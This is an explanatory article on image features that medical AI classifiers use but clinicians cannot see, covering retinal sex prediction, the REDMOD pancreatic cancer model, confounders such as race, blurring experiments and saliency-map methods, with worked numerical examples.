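# Explaining to clinicians the features in medical images that AI reads and they cannot see

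## What it means for a clinician not to see a feature

An image classifier is a computer model trained to estimate the probability that a label, such as "male" or "cancer", applies to an image. Developers mostly build medical classifiers to do jobs that doctors already do, like finding a tumour on a scan. But some classifiers predict things that trained clinicians cannot read from the same image. One type can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Another, from the Mayo Clinic, flags pancreatic cancer on scans that radiologists had read as normal, typically more than a year before the diagnosis. A hidden feature is a property of the image that a classifier uses but clinicians do not recognise when they look at it.

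Several research groups have tried to show clinicians what these hidden features are. How to do this depends on why clinicians cannot see them, and there is more than one possible reason.

### Labels from outside the image

Much of the work uses fundus photographs, colour photographs of the back of the eye taken through the pupil. They show the retina as an orange field, with branching blood vessels that converge on the optic disc, a pale, roughly round patch where the nerve fibres leave the eye for the brain. The macula, which serves central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre. Doctors study these photographs for signs of diabetes, glaucoma and high blood pressure. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that doctors have been examining living retinas since the mid-1800s.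 In that time, doctors did not learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) explain how a neural network learns to predict these risk factors. Their network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on the pixel values, with 22 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's prediction with the known label and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, which held photographs from 284,335 patients. The researchers then test the network on patients who were not in that set.

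This procedure doesn't require anyone to be able to read the label from the image. For many medical classifiers, an expert does diagnose the image, and the classifier learns to reproduce the expert's judgement. Poplin and colleagues instead used the patient's recorded sex, smoking status, blood pressure, a blood test result, and whether the patient had a major cardiovascular event within the next five years. The pancreatic classifier's label is a diagnosis made three to 36 months after the scan. Korot and colleagues took their labels from a central registry, which some participants had corrected. In one of their test photographs, the registered sex and the genetic sex disagreed, and the classifier's answer matched the genetic sex. That match proves very little, since a random guess would be right half the time, but the disagreement is a reminder that labels taken from records can include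 the records' errors.

A network trained on labelled images can find links in the data between image and label that no expert taught it. It can also pick up links that have nothing to do with the body. These come from confounders, which are things that occur alongside the label in the data but aren't part of the condition, such as make-up or the way a technician took an X-ray.

### What AUC measures

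The usual score for a classifier is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.0.

Suppose a classifier gives the probability of "male" for six fundus photographs. The three men get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three women get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a man with a woman, and the man scores higher in all of them except the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the man scores higher, which is eight out of nine, or 0.89.

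The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it. It differs from the share of correct answers, which depends on the cutoff chosen between "male" and "female". Korot and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of the photographs correctly. Researchers can compare clinicians with classifiers on the same scale by asking the clinicians to rate each image from 0 to 100 and calculating their AUC.

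### Four ways of not seeing

A clinician may fail to see a feature because nobody has ever looked for it, and the remedy is to point it out. If the feature is too faint for the eye to resolve, the remedy is to amplify it. If it is spread thinly over the whole image, the remedy is to measure it. A clinician may also respond to a feature without being able to name it, and the remedy then is practice with feedback.

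People miss clearly visible things when they have no reason to look for them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with a similar result for real disease. Specialists doing routine reads of brain scans missed the presence of lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while two radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The signs of a patient's sex in a retinal image could well be another example. The patient's sex is already in the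 notes, and Korot and colleagues say that predicting it has no clinical use, so no eye doctor has had a reason to search for these signs.

People can quickly learn to see a feature once it is pointed out. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, studied a skill that professionals spent years perfecting. People with no experience sorted 18 pictures of chick genitalia into male and female with 60.5% accuracy. They then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet, which told them where to find a small swelling and that it is round in males and pointed or flat in females, and their accuracy rose to 84%. A comparison group that saw the pictures twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals got 72% on the same pictures, which were mostly of rare and difficult types. A man who had sexed 55 million chicks circled the critical region for Biederman and Shiffrar,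 but no such expert exists for a feature that people cannot see.

Other differences are physically in the image but too faint to notice. A computed tomography (CT) image, built up from X-rays, can hold 4,096 levels of grey. According to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, people can distinguish perhaps 700 to 900, and the displays that radiologists use show 256. Radiologists therefore use "windowing", which spreads a chosen band of the original values over the full range from black to white. *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings* (Zhou and Tian, 2025) shows how much the choice of window can matter. Four physicists looked for a faint rod, 10 mm across, in 720 images of a test object, half of which contained it. Reading by consensus with the standard window, they found the rod in 21% of the images that contained it. On the same scans, they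 found it in 47% when they set the window themselves and in 70% when Zhou and Tian's software chose the settings. (Zhou and Tian work for Siemens, which makes CT scanners.) However, the physicists knew what they were looking for, and the software works by maximising the contrast between a chosen target and its background, so using it to amplify a hidden feature would require finding that feature first.

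A feature that clinicians do not see is not necessarily too faint for them to see. Korot and colleagues found that their classifier still got 77% of photographs right when the image quality was too poor for specialists to grade. They suggest that it uses slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish, but they did not test this. Ajit Goenka, senior author of the pancreatic study, says in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that the relevant information is below the threshold of human perception. The study separates "missed" cancers from "visually occult" ones, where experts find no mass even on a second look, which makes simple inattention a less likely explanation. But experts looking again for a mass could still miss some other sign that nobody had thought of. The study's classifier also uses hundreds of measurements of tissue texture,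 which suggests a signal that is spread out at least as much as one that is faint.

A signal can be spread so thinly across an image that no single part reveals it. Suppose a measurement at one spot on the retina is slightly higher in men, by a fifth of the usual spread among people of the same sex. On its own it gives an AUC of about 0.56 (assuming bell-shaped distributions), and nobody would notice it by eye. If 100 such measurements from different spots vary independently and are averaged, the difference between men and women stays the same while the random variation shrinks tenfold, and the AUC rises to about 0.92. Neighbouring spots in a real retina are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a computer can combine measurements across a whole image in a way that a human viewer cannot. Poplin and colleagues suspected something similar for diastolic blood pressure and body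 mass index, because their maps of the regions that mattered for those two predictions were either uniform or highlighted the rim of the photograph.

Measurement helps when a clinician cannot see a feature. Radiomics, as *Detection of pancreatic cancer with two- and three-dimensional radiomic analysis* defines it, means extracting numbers for density, shape and texture from an image and analysing them. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of known retinal measurements, including the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. A clinician can understand each of these measurements and check it with a ruler or a colour reading. The networks did better, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97, so either they use something more than these measurements or they combine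 them better. They also had far more photographs to learn from.

Finally, viewers respond to some features without knowing what they are. Radiologists sometimes report a gut feeling that something is wrong with an image before they can say what. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* by showing 23 breast specialists each mammogram for half a second and asking them to rate how abnormal it was. Some of the mammograms came from women who later developed breast cancer but had no visible sign of it yet. Twenty of the 23 specialists rated these above normal mammograms more often than not. The effect was small, with a median AUC of about 0.555, and the best reader reached 0.674. In an earlier experiment, described in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists could tell after half a second that a mammogram was abnormal, but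 did no better than chance at marking where. The signal may be spread across the image, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* links their first impressions to texture measurements computed over the whole mammogram.

If nobody can put a feature into words, the obvious way to teach it is by example, with the learner guessing and then hearing the right answer. People do learn this way, even from features that *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* calls "difficult to verbalise". The results for mammograms are weak so far. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people without medical backgrounds trained over nine sessions of 720 mammograms each. The group as a whole did not improve significantly. Nine people whose scores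 had risen during training also did better on the test straight afterwards, but they had lost most of the gain about a week later.

The professional chick sexers had learned by example, sorting live birds that experts then checked. They needed around two months to reach 95% accuracy and years to master the rare types, and none remembered seeing a diagram like the one Biederman and Shiffrar drew. So a feature that experts use without naming may still be possible to put into words. And when an attempt to teach a hidden feature fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong method.

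### Where, what and why

An explanation of a classifier can aim to show where in the image the signal is, what it is, or why it goes with the label. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) distinguish the "where" from the "what" in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. Most explanation methods produce a heat map of important pixels, which shows a location but generally not which feature of the thing there matters, such as its texture, shape or size.

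Knowing where in an image a classifier responds does not tell a clinician what it responds to or why that feature helps predict the result. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), summarising a study, discuss two classifiers that used photographs of the front of the eye. One predicted high blood sugar and responded to a paler eyelid margin, among other things. The other predicted low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and responded to eyeliner. A heat map might well highlight the same strip of eyelid for both. Lang and Cole-Lewis connect the pale margin to earlier research linking diabetes with disease of the eyelid's oil glands. They say the eyeliner probably reflects the fact that women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin than men. Both explanations are hypotheses that a panel of experts reached by discussion, and the method does not establish causes.

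The reason a classifier works matters a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to rely on it. A classifier that depended heavily on eyeliner could have a respectable AUC on the data used to develop it and still be of little use in a clinic where most patients are men, or for a woman who isn't wearing any.

Chick sexers could settle a disagreement about a chick's sex by cutting the bird open. Anyone can likewise check a retinal classifier's answers against a registry, but that doesn't examine the feature it used to reach them. If an AI predicts a cancer that no radiologist can find on the scan, even checking the answer may take more than a year. AI alignment researchers study a general form of this problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. For hidden features in medical images, the more concrete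 question is what would let an expert check a feature rather than take it on trust.

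## Evidence that images carry signals clinicians do not read

Researchers have to show that a hidden feature exists before anyone can explain it to clinicians. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a classifier's answers with what clinicians can read from the same kind of image. Some researchers have also altered the images, for example by blurring them, to find out what the classifier's answers depend on.

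### A patient's sex in the retina

Poplin and colleagues' network predicted sex from fundus photographs with an AUC of 0.97 in patients it had not been trained on. It predicted smoking from the same photographs much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.71.

Korot and colleagues reached 0.93 for sex with far fewer resources than Poplin and colleagues, who used more than 1.5 million photographs from EyePACS, an American eye-screening programme, and others from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Korot and colleagues trained on 84,743 photographs, all from UK Biobank. They used a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically, so the clinicians on the team wrote no code. They retrained the classifier and got 0.93 again. The signal is evidently not hard for a network to find, but the two studies are not fully independent, since both used UK Biobank.

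Korot and colleagues' classifier was less accurate on photographs from a different source, getting 86.5% right on UK Biobank but 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Many of the Moorfields patients had disease at the fovea, and accuracy was 69.4% on their photographs, compared with 85.4% on the rest. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses the fovea, an area that Poplin's attention maps also highlighted. This is a reasonable guess, but a disease that reaches the fovea often affects other parts of the retina too.

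Both teams at first assumed, without formally testing it, that eye doctors couldn't do this. Ophthalmologists did no better than chance when other researchers later asked them to guess.

An AUC of 0.97 on new patients leaves little doubt that the photographs contain information about sex. But we can't tell from it what that information is, or even whether it comes from the retina. If men and women tended to hold their heads differently in front of the camera, a classifier could learn to use that difference and reach the same AUC.

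### Pancreatic cancer on scans read as normal

*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee et al., 2026) directly compares the Mayo Clinic team's pancreatic classifier, REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection MODel), with radiologists. The team collected CT scans from 219 people who later developed pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had read all of these scans as normal at the time, and BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, says a quarter of them dated from more than two years before diagnosis. The team also used 1,243 scans from people who remained free of pancreatic cancer for at least three years. It trained REDMOD on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493, including 63 from people who later developed the cancer.

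REDMOD had an AUC of 0.82 on the test scans. At its default cutoff, it flagged 46 of the 63 people later diagnosed with cancer (a sensitivity of 73.0%), a median of 475 days before their diagnosis. It correctly cleared 81.1% of the other 430 people (the specificity) and raised about 81 false alarms. Two radiologists who read the scans without knowing the outcomes had a sensitivity of 38.9%. The gap was wider on scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, where REDMOD's sensitivity was 68% and the radiologists' was 23%, but the test set had few such scans.

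These percentages may overstate how far behind the radiologists were. Anyone can raise their sensitivity by flagging more scans, but they will also raise more false alarms, and the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons, according to GI & Hepatology News. It would be fairer to compare sensitivities at the same rate of false alarms. The two radiologists were also fairly junior, with three years of experience after residency (Hall, 2026, *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*).

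The radiologists flagged more than a third of the future cancers, even though the original readers had found nothing suspicious on any of these scans. Some of those flags may have been correct only by chance. But in an earlier study by Mukherjee and others, which *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* summarises, radiologists had an AUC of 0.66 on scans taken before diagnosis, which is clearly better than guessing. So radiologists who are looking for early pancreatic cancer can probably see some sign of it, though much less than a classifier can extract. Radiologists do far better when the task is to detect pancreatic cancer more generally. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison in which 68 radiologists had an AUC of 0.88 and an AI system had 0.92.

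The classifier in Mukherjee's earlier study had an AUC of 0.98 on scans from 155 future patients and 265 controls. People had outlined the pancreas by hand on each scan, whereas REDMOD's software does this automatically. The AUC was only 0.82 in the larger study, which is a reason not to put much weight on very high scores from small studies.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested REDMOD on scans from other sources. It correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 people in a public dataset. None of these people had pancreatic cancer, so the tests measured only false alarms, not how many cancers REDMOD would catch at another hospital. When the same patient had more than one scan, REDMOD gave the same result 90–92% of the time, so it was probably not responding to random noise in a single scan. It could still have been responding to something other than cancer.

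Diabetes is one possible explanation for REDMOD's results. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) explains that about 25% of patients develop diabetes in the three years before their pancreatic cancer is found, apparently because the cancer is already disturbing their metabolism. The researchers matched future patients and controls by age, sex and scan date. If more of the future patients had diabetes, REDMOD could have learned to recognise the pancreatic changes that go with it. Age could also have contributed a little, since the future patients averaged 69 and the controls 64 despite the matching. A classifier that detected diabetes or age would still score better than chance on this test set, but it would add little for a doctor who already knows the patient's age and blood sugar.

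### An exact formula for something nobody sees

REDMOD is easier to analyse than a network that works directly on pixels. Its software first outlines the pancreas and then computes 968 radiomic features, each from an explicit formula. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* says the team narrowed these to 40 with a method that favours features that are associated with the diagnosis but don't duplicate one another. Two standard statistical methods then combine them into a risk score.

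About 90% of the 40 features measure texture after a wavelet filter has separated the detail in the scan by size. In its simplest form, the filter takes neighbouring pixels in pairs and records each pair's average and difference. The differences capture the finest detail. The filter then repeats this on the averages to capture detail twice as coarse, and so on.

Suppose two strips of tissue have these brightness values:

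- Strip A: 50, 50, 50, 50, 54, 54, 54, 54
- Strip B: 50, 54, 50, 54, 50, 54, 50, 54

Both strips contain four 50s and four 54s, so measurements that ignore position, such as the average of 52, are the same for both. The wavelet filter gives different results for the two strips. In the first round, every pair differs by 0 in strip A and by 4 in strip B, leaving averages of 50, 50, 54, 54 for strip A and 52, 52, 52, 52 for strip B. In the second round, all the differences are 0. In the third, the difference is 4 in strip A and 0 in strip B. The filter therefore gives a number for the fine texture in strip B and another for the coarse texture in strip A.

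A radiologist would have trouble seeing either pattern. A typical display setting for the abdomen spreads 400 brightness units over 256 shades of grey, so a difference of four units is less than three shades. In a real scan, random noise would also hide the difference, though software can average most of the noise away over thousands of pixels.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared filtered features with unfiltered ones. The AUC was 0.82 with the filter and 0.74 without it, so the filter helped, but much of the signal was there without it. Hall quotes the team's interpretation that the earliest signs of the cancer are "subtle multiscale textural disruptions" in the pancreas.

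REDMOD's 40 features have exact formulas but are still invisible to radiologists. Anyone with the scan and the software could recompute the numbers, but the pancreas would still look normal to a radiologist. The formulas also don't identify what has changed in the tissue. The paper's abstract calls REDMOD "mechanistically grounded", but the comparison of filtered and unfiltered features only shows which numbers are useful for prediction. Finding out what they reflect would require comparing them with the tissue itself, for example under a microscope.

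It isn't clear where in the pancreas the signal is. There was no visible tumour to mark on the training scans, so the team designed REDMOD to assess the whole gland. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) says researchers are studying whether the signal comes from the place where the tumour later appears. If it does, that would be good evidence that REDMOD detects the cancer itself, and doctors would know where to take a tissue sample.

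Another group of radiomic models suggests that part of the early signal may be in something radiologists can see. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (2025) reports that measurements of the main pancreatic duct, the tube that drains the gland, significantly improved predictions over various periods of up to ten years. The duct doesn't show up on every scan, however. The study supports the general claim that scans contain early signs of pancreatic cancer, but it doesn't replicate REDMOD because it used different features.

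### Trying REDMOD on new patients

All of REDMOD's results so far come from old scans of people whose outcomes were already known. In the test set, 13% of the people went on to develop cancer, a much higher share than in any group doctors would realistically screen. A flag would therefore be more likely to be a false alarm in screening than in the test set.

Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer puts the three-year risk for a patient who might be screened at 3%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 30 would develop pancreatic cancer. If REDMOD did as well as in the test, it would flag about 22 of them, along with about 183 of the 970 who would not develop it. About 11% of the flagged patients would therefore have cancer within three years, which is close to the potential risk of 12 to 15% that Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer reports when REDMOD is combined with other factors. An increase from 3% to 11% or more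 could justify further tests, and REDMOD's developers present it as a way to choose patients for follow-up rather than as a diagnosis. But a radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan cannot tell whether the flag is a false alarm.

The AI-PACED trial is meant to test how REDMOD works in practice. It is for people aged 50 to 85 whose diabetes began within the past 180 days and who have a raised score on ENDPAC, a checklist for estimating the risk of pancreatic cancer in new diabetics. The National Cancer Institute lists its site at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, as active. Participants choose one of three groups. The first has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after six months and after a year, the second has only the blood tests, and the third has neither. The researchers follow everyone's medical records for up to 36 months. They plan to compare REDMOD's results with radiologists'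 reports, each produced without access to the other, and to count the follow-up procedures that false alarms lead to.

Because every participant has new diabetes, REDMOD can't succeed in this trial just by recognising diabetes. But a reliable estimate of its sensitivity will need a much larger study. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* gives a planned enrolment of 100 people. At a risk of 3%, about three of them would develop pancreatic cancer, and not all of those three would be in the group that has scans. The trial can still show whether patients turn up for repeated scans and roughly how often REDMOD raises false alarms. The 2026 review of AI in pancreatic cancer found no evidence yet that any AI system for reading pancreatic scans leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

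### Blurring mammograms

Comparing scores can show that a classifier gets more information from an image than clinicians do, but not which part of the image it uses. To find out, researchers can remove something from the image and see whether the classifier's answers get worse.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to remove fine detail. Any image can be broken down into overlapping patterns of light and dark stripes, from broad to very narrow. Narrow stripes have a high "frequency" because they repeat often, and the blur weakens them more than broad ones. At the strongest setting, stripes that repeat every 4 mm on the breast keep 61% of their contrast, those that repeat every 2 mm keep 14%, and those that repeat every 1 mm practically disappear.

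Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and decided whether each breast contained a cancer. For every reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine levels of blur, from none to the strongest. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, so nobody could remember a sharper version of it. The researchers also trained five networks on sharp images and had them read all 720 exams at all nine levels.

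This left gaps in the radiologists' data, which Makino and colleagues filled with a statistical model. The model treats the log-odds that a reader calls a breast malignant as a sum of four terms:

log-odds = type of lesion + individual case + effect of blur + individual reader

The researchers were interested in the term for blur. The other terms account for differences in how suspicious the cases are and how readily readers call cancer. The researchers estimated the effect of blur separately for two types of lesion and for people and networks. They also measured how well each set of readers could still separate malignant breasts from the rest.

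Blur made both radiologists and networks worse on microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. This is unsurprising, because radiologists often have to zoom in to see the specks at all. On soft tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of the breast tissue, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. If the researchers had analyzed both types of lesion together, they would have wrongly concluded that people and networks respond to blur in much the same way.

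Makino and colleagues then tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail the networks used. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas, up to three per image, in 120 exams. The researchers then blurred only the marked areas, only the rest, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked areas hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the marked areas hurt it less. So the fine detail the networks relied on for these lesions was mostly outside the areas radiologists found most suspicious.

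A network trained only on sharp images might do badly on blurred ones simply because it has never seen any, so its poor performance doesn't prove that the lost detail contains signs of cancer that radiologists overlook. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, these networks separated malignant breasts from the rest about as well as the originals had on sharp images. For microcalcifications, the new networks still got worse with heavy blur, so the detail lost there had contained useful information.

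The original networks were thus sensitive to fine detail that they didn't need. People and networks seem to use different features for soft tissue lesions, as Makino and colleagues conclude, but the experiment doesn't show that a radiologist would learn anything new about cancer from the networks' features. The evidence is also limited in places, since only 30 of the cases were malignant soft tissue lesions.

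### Race in filtered X-rays

Retraining a network on altered images, unlike testing an existing one on them, shows how much information is left in the images, whether or not the original network used it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* to look for the source of another signal that clinicians don't read.

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues also mention a study by Jabbour and others, using 1,296 chest X-rays, in which the AUC was only 0.66. They suggest that the way that study reused networks from other datasets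 may explain the difference.

The obvious explanations did not account for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with 0.54. The diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers cut off the brightest part of the X-rays, where bone appears. The networks still had AUCs of about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible. The AUC fell further, to 0.75, when the researchers trained a network on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases.

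They then trained networks on filtered X-rays. Some had lost their fine detail, as in Makino and colleagues' experiment, and performance fell substantially only once the images were very blurred. Others kept fine detail but not broad shapes, and the networks still predicted race well from these even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. When they shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC stayed above 0.95, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 by 4.

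The researchers also could not trace the signal to one part of the image. They divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one square had little effect on how well the model predicted race. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the areas that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or more.

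These experiments are good evidence that the signal exists at many levels of detail and in many parts of the image. That makes it very hard to show to anyone, because there is no single region to circle or kind of detail to amplify. A network can also use different information after each alteration, so the signal may be several unrelated ones, each enough on its own.

At least part of the signal that networks use to predict race seems to come from the way the X-rays were taken. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical factors affect networks' predictions of race. One such factor is the patient's position. Patients who are well enough usually stand with their back to the X-ray source, while very ill patients are often X-rayed from the front in bed. If one racial group in a hospital's records had more of its X-rays taken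 in bed, a network could use position as a clue to race without detecting any physical difference between the groups.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because their networks also worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. However, the same machine can take X-rays in different positions and with different settings, so their result and Lotter's can both be right. Although these technical factors explain only some of the signal, Lotter also found that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis bias, which is the tendency of some classifiers to call sick patients healthy more often in some groups than in others.

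Race also shows that the label an AI predicts may not be biological. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and use patients' self-reported race. A signal that predicts such a label could come from patients' bodies, their living conditions or the care they received. The study's experiments ruled out several simple explanations but could not show which of these sources the networks were detecting.

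### What radiologists' eyes respond to

All of these studies assess clinicians only by their answers, but clinicians' eyes may register more than their answers show. In a 2025 study reported by Popular Science, Gregory DiGirolamo of the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest CT scans for nodules. When radiologists looked directly at a nodule but called the scan normal, their gaze stayed on the spot longer and their pupils widened.

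DiGirolamo's explanation is that the brain detects the nodule without the radiologist becoming aware of it. This would fit the experiments in which radiologists sensed after half a second that a mammogram was abnormal but couldn't say where. But radiologists might also look longer at a spot they had noticed, considered and judged harmless. The finding shows that radiologists sometimes see nodules they don't report. Because they already know how to recognise nodules, it doesn't show that their eyes respond to features nobody has taught them, such as the texture REDMOD measures.

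A follow-up experiment with pigeons comes a little closer to answering that question. DiGirolamo's team chose pigeons because their vision resembles the unconscious part of human vision. The team trained six birds to tell CT clips with lung nodules from clips without them, rewarding half for picking out nodules and half for picking out clean scans. The birds also recognised emphysema and hazy "ground-glass" nodules, which they had not been trained on and which look quite different to people. DiGirolamo thinks all three conditions may share a visual sign that people don't consciously notice. Alternatively, the pigeons may have learned what a healthy lung looks like and treated anything else as abnormal.

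## Saliency maps: showing where the classifier looks

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels or regions that most influence a classifier's output for one image. Researchers can usually make one for an existing classifier without redesigning it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), a review of about 409 brain-imaging studies, reports that such after-the-fact methods are the most common kind in medical imaging. A saliency map can indicate only where a signal is, and it may get the location wrong. The most direct check requires an expert who already knows the right location.

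### From gradients to heat maps

The simplest saliency map measures how much the classifier's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the score S with respect to the pixel's brightness x:

map value at pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-pixel example. Suppose the pixels have brightness x₁ and x₂, and the score for "male" is 3x₁ − x₂. Making the first pixel one unit brighter raises the score by 3, and making the second one unit brighter lowers it by 1, so the map is (3, −1). This model has the same map for every image, but in a deep network the gradients, and therefore the maps, vary from image to image.

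Gradients only describe the effect of small changes, so they can be misleading. Suppose the score rises by one for each unit of a pixel's brightness until it reaches 10, and the pixel's brightness is 50. Changing the brightness slightly makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would drop from 10 to 0 if the pixel were black. A method called integrated gradients averages the pixel's gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. Here the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.2, and 0.2 × 50 gives the pixel credit for all 10 points.

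Some pixel-level methods also give nearly the same map for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog" in a picture containing both. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a coarser method that avoids this. It uses the network's feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that the network calculates on the way to its answer. Each feature map records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the Z squares of the grid:

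αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all squares

It then multiplies each feature map Aₖ by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

Grad-CAM map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with four squares, and the class is "male". The gradients for the first feature map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. Those for the second are −0.5, −1.0, 0 and −0.5, so its weight is −0.5.

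| Square | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The heat map highlights the left side of the image, especially the top. The squares on the right counted against "male", but they look the same as squares that made no difference. Someone who wants to see the evidence for "female" has to make a second map.

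The addition also hides which feature map was responsible. If one responded to the width of the blood vessels and another to the colour of the tissue, the final map would combine their responses into a single number for each square. The grid is coarse too. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 by 14 squares, so one square can cover several structures.

### Maps of sex in the retina

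Poplin and colleagues used a different method, "soft attention", to find which parts of the retina matter for predicting sex and other risk factors. A soft attention network calculates a weight for each region as part of making its prediction, and the map displays those weights. The researchers made 100 maps for each risk factor, shuffled them and asked three ophthalmologists to tick the features that each map highlighted. The ophthalmologists did not know what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, they ticked the optic disc in 78% of cases, the vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in 50%.

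The optic disc result is more informative than the vessel result. For age, smoking, systolic blood pressure and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), 78% to 98% of the maps highlighted vessels, so vessels are not particular to sex. They also run across so much of the retina that a map could easily highlight them by accident. Only 14% to 33% of the maps for those other risk factors highlighted the disc.

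However, Poplin and colleagues made the maps with smaller, less powerful networks trained only for that purpose, not with the network that had an AUC of 0.97. That network may have used other features.

A BagNet is a classifier that provides its own explanation. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced this type of network for everyday photographs. It scores each small patch of the image, ignores how the patches are arranged, and averages the scores. Suppose four patches score +2.0, +0.4, −1.2 and 0, where positive numbers favour "male". The average is 0.3, so the network leans towards "male", and each patch contributes a quarter of its score, which gives +0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and 0. Unlike a gradient map, these contributions fully account for the network's score.

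In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021) trained a BagNet on fundus photographs, mainly from UK Biobank. It predicted sex about as well as Inception-v3, the type of network that gave Poplin and colleagues their best results. Most of the evidence came from the optic disc, where patches mostly favoured "male", and the macula, where they mostly favoured "female".

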